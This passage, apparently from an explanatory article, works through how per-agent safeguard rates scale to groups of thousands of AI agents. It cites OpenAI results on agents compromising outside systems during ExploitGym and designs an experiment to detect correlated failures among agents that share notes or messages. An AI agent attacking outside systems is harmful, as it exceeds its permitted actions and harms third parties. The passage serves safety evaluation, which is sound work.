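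The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. OpenAI reports from preliminary experiments that the prompts and software it uses in its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. If these safeguards cut each agent's chance of starting an attack from 1% to 0.01%, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least one agent in a group of 1,000 would start one, and an 86% chance in a group of 20,000.

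A developer could test how well single-run results apply to groups by measuring the harm rate among isolated instances and using it to predict the number of failures in groups. A reasonable experiment might use groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with either no impossible tasks or one in five. Some groups would have no contact between agents, some would share a set of notes that every agent could read, and the rest would let agents exchange messages. With 60 groups for each of the 18 combinations, the experiment would need about 400,000 agents, several times as many as OpenAI launched in July. The developer would have to run them in a closed environment, clear all shared storage between groups, and avoid training the model on any of the results.

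Sixty groups would be enough to estimate the variance in the number of failures to within a standard error of about 20% of its value. In groups of 1,000, a correlation of 0.01 would make the variance 11 times as large as independence predicts, which the developer would be very likely to notice. In groups of 10, the same correlation would raise the variance by only 9%, too little to detect. With 60 groups, the developer would still have a 55% chance of missing a common cause that affects one group in 100, so it should run about 300 groups of whichever combination is closest to the planned deployment.

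If the predictions held in every combination, and then for a larger group and a second model, the company could reasonably use single-run rates to make forecasts about similar groups. If they held only for agents with no contact, the company could use single-run rates for isolated instances but would have to test connected ones as a group. If they failed even for isolated agents, something in the setup would be making the agents fail together, and the company should look for the cause in whatever they all read.
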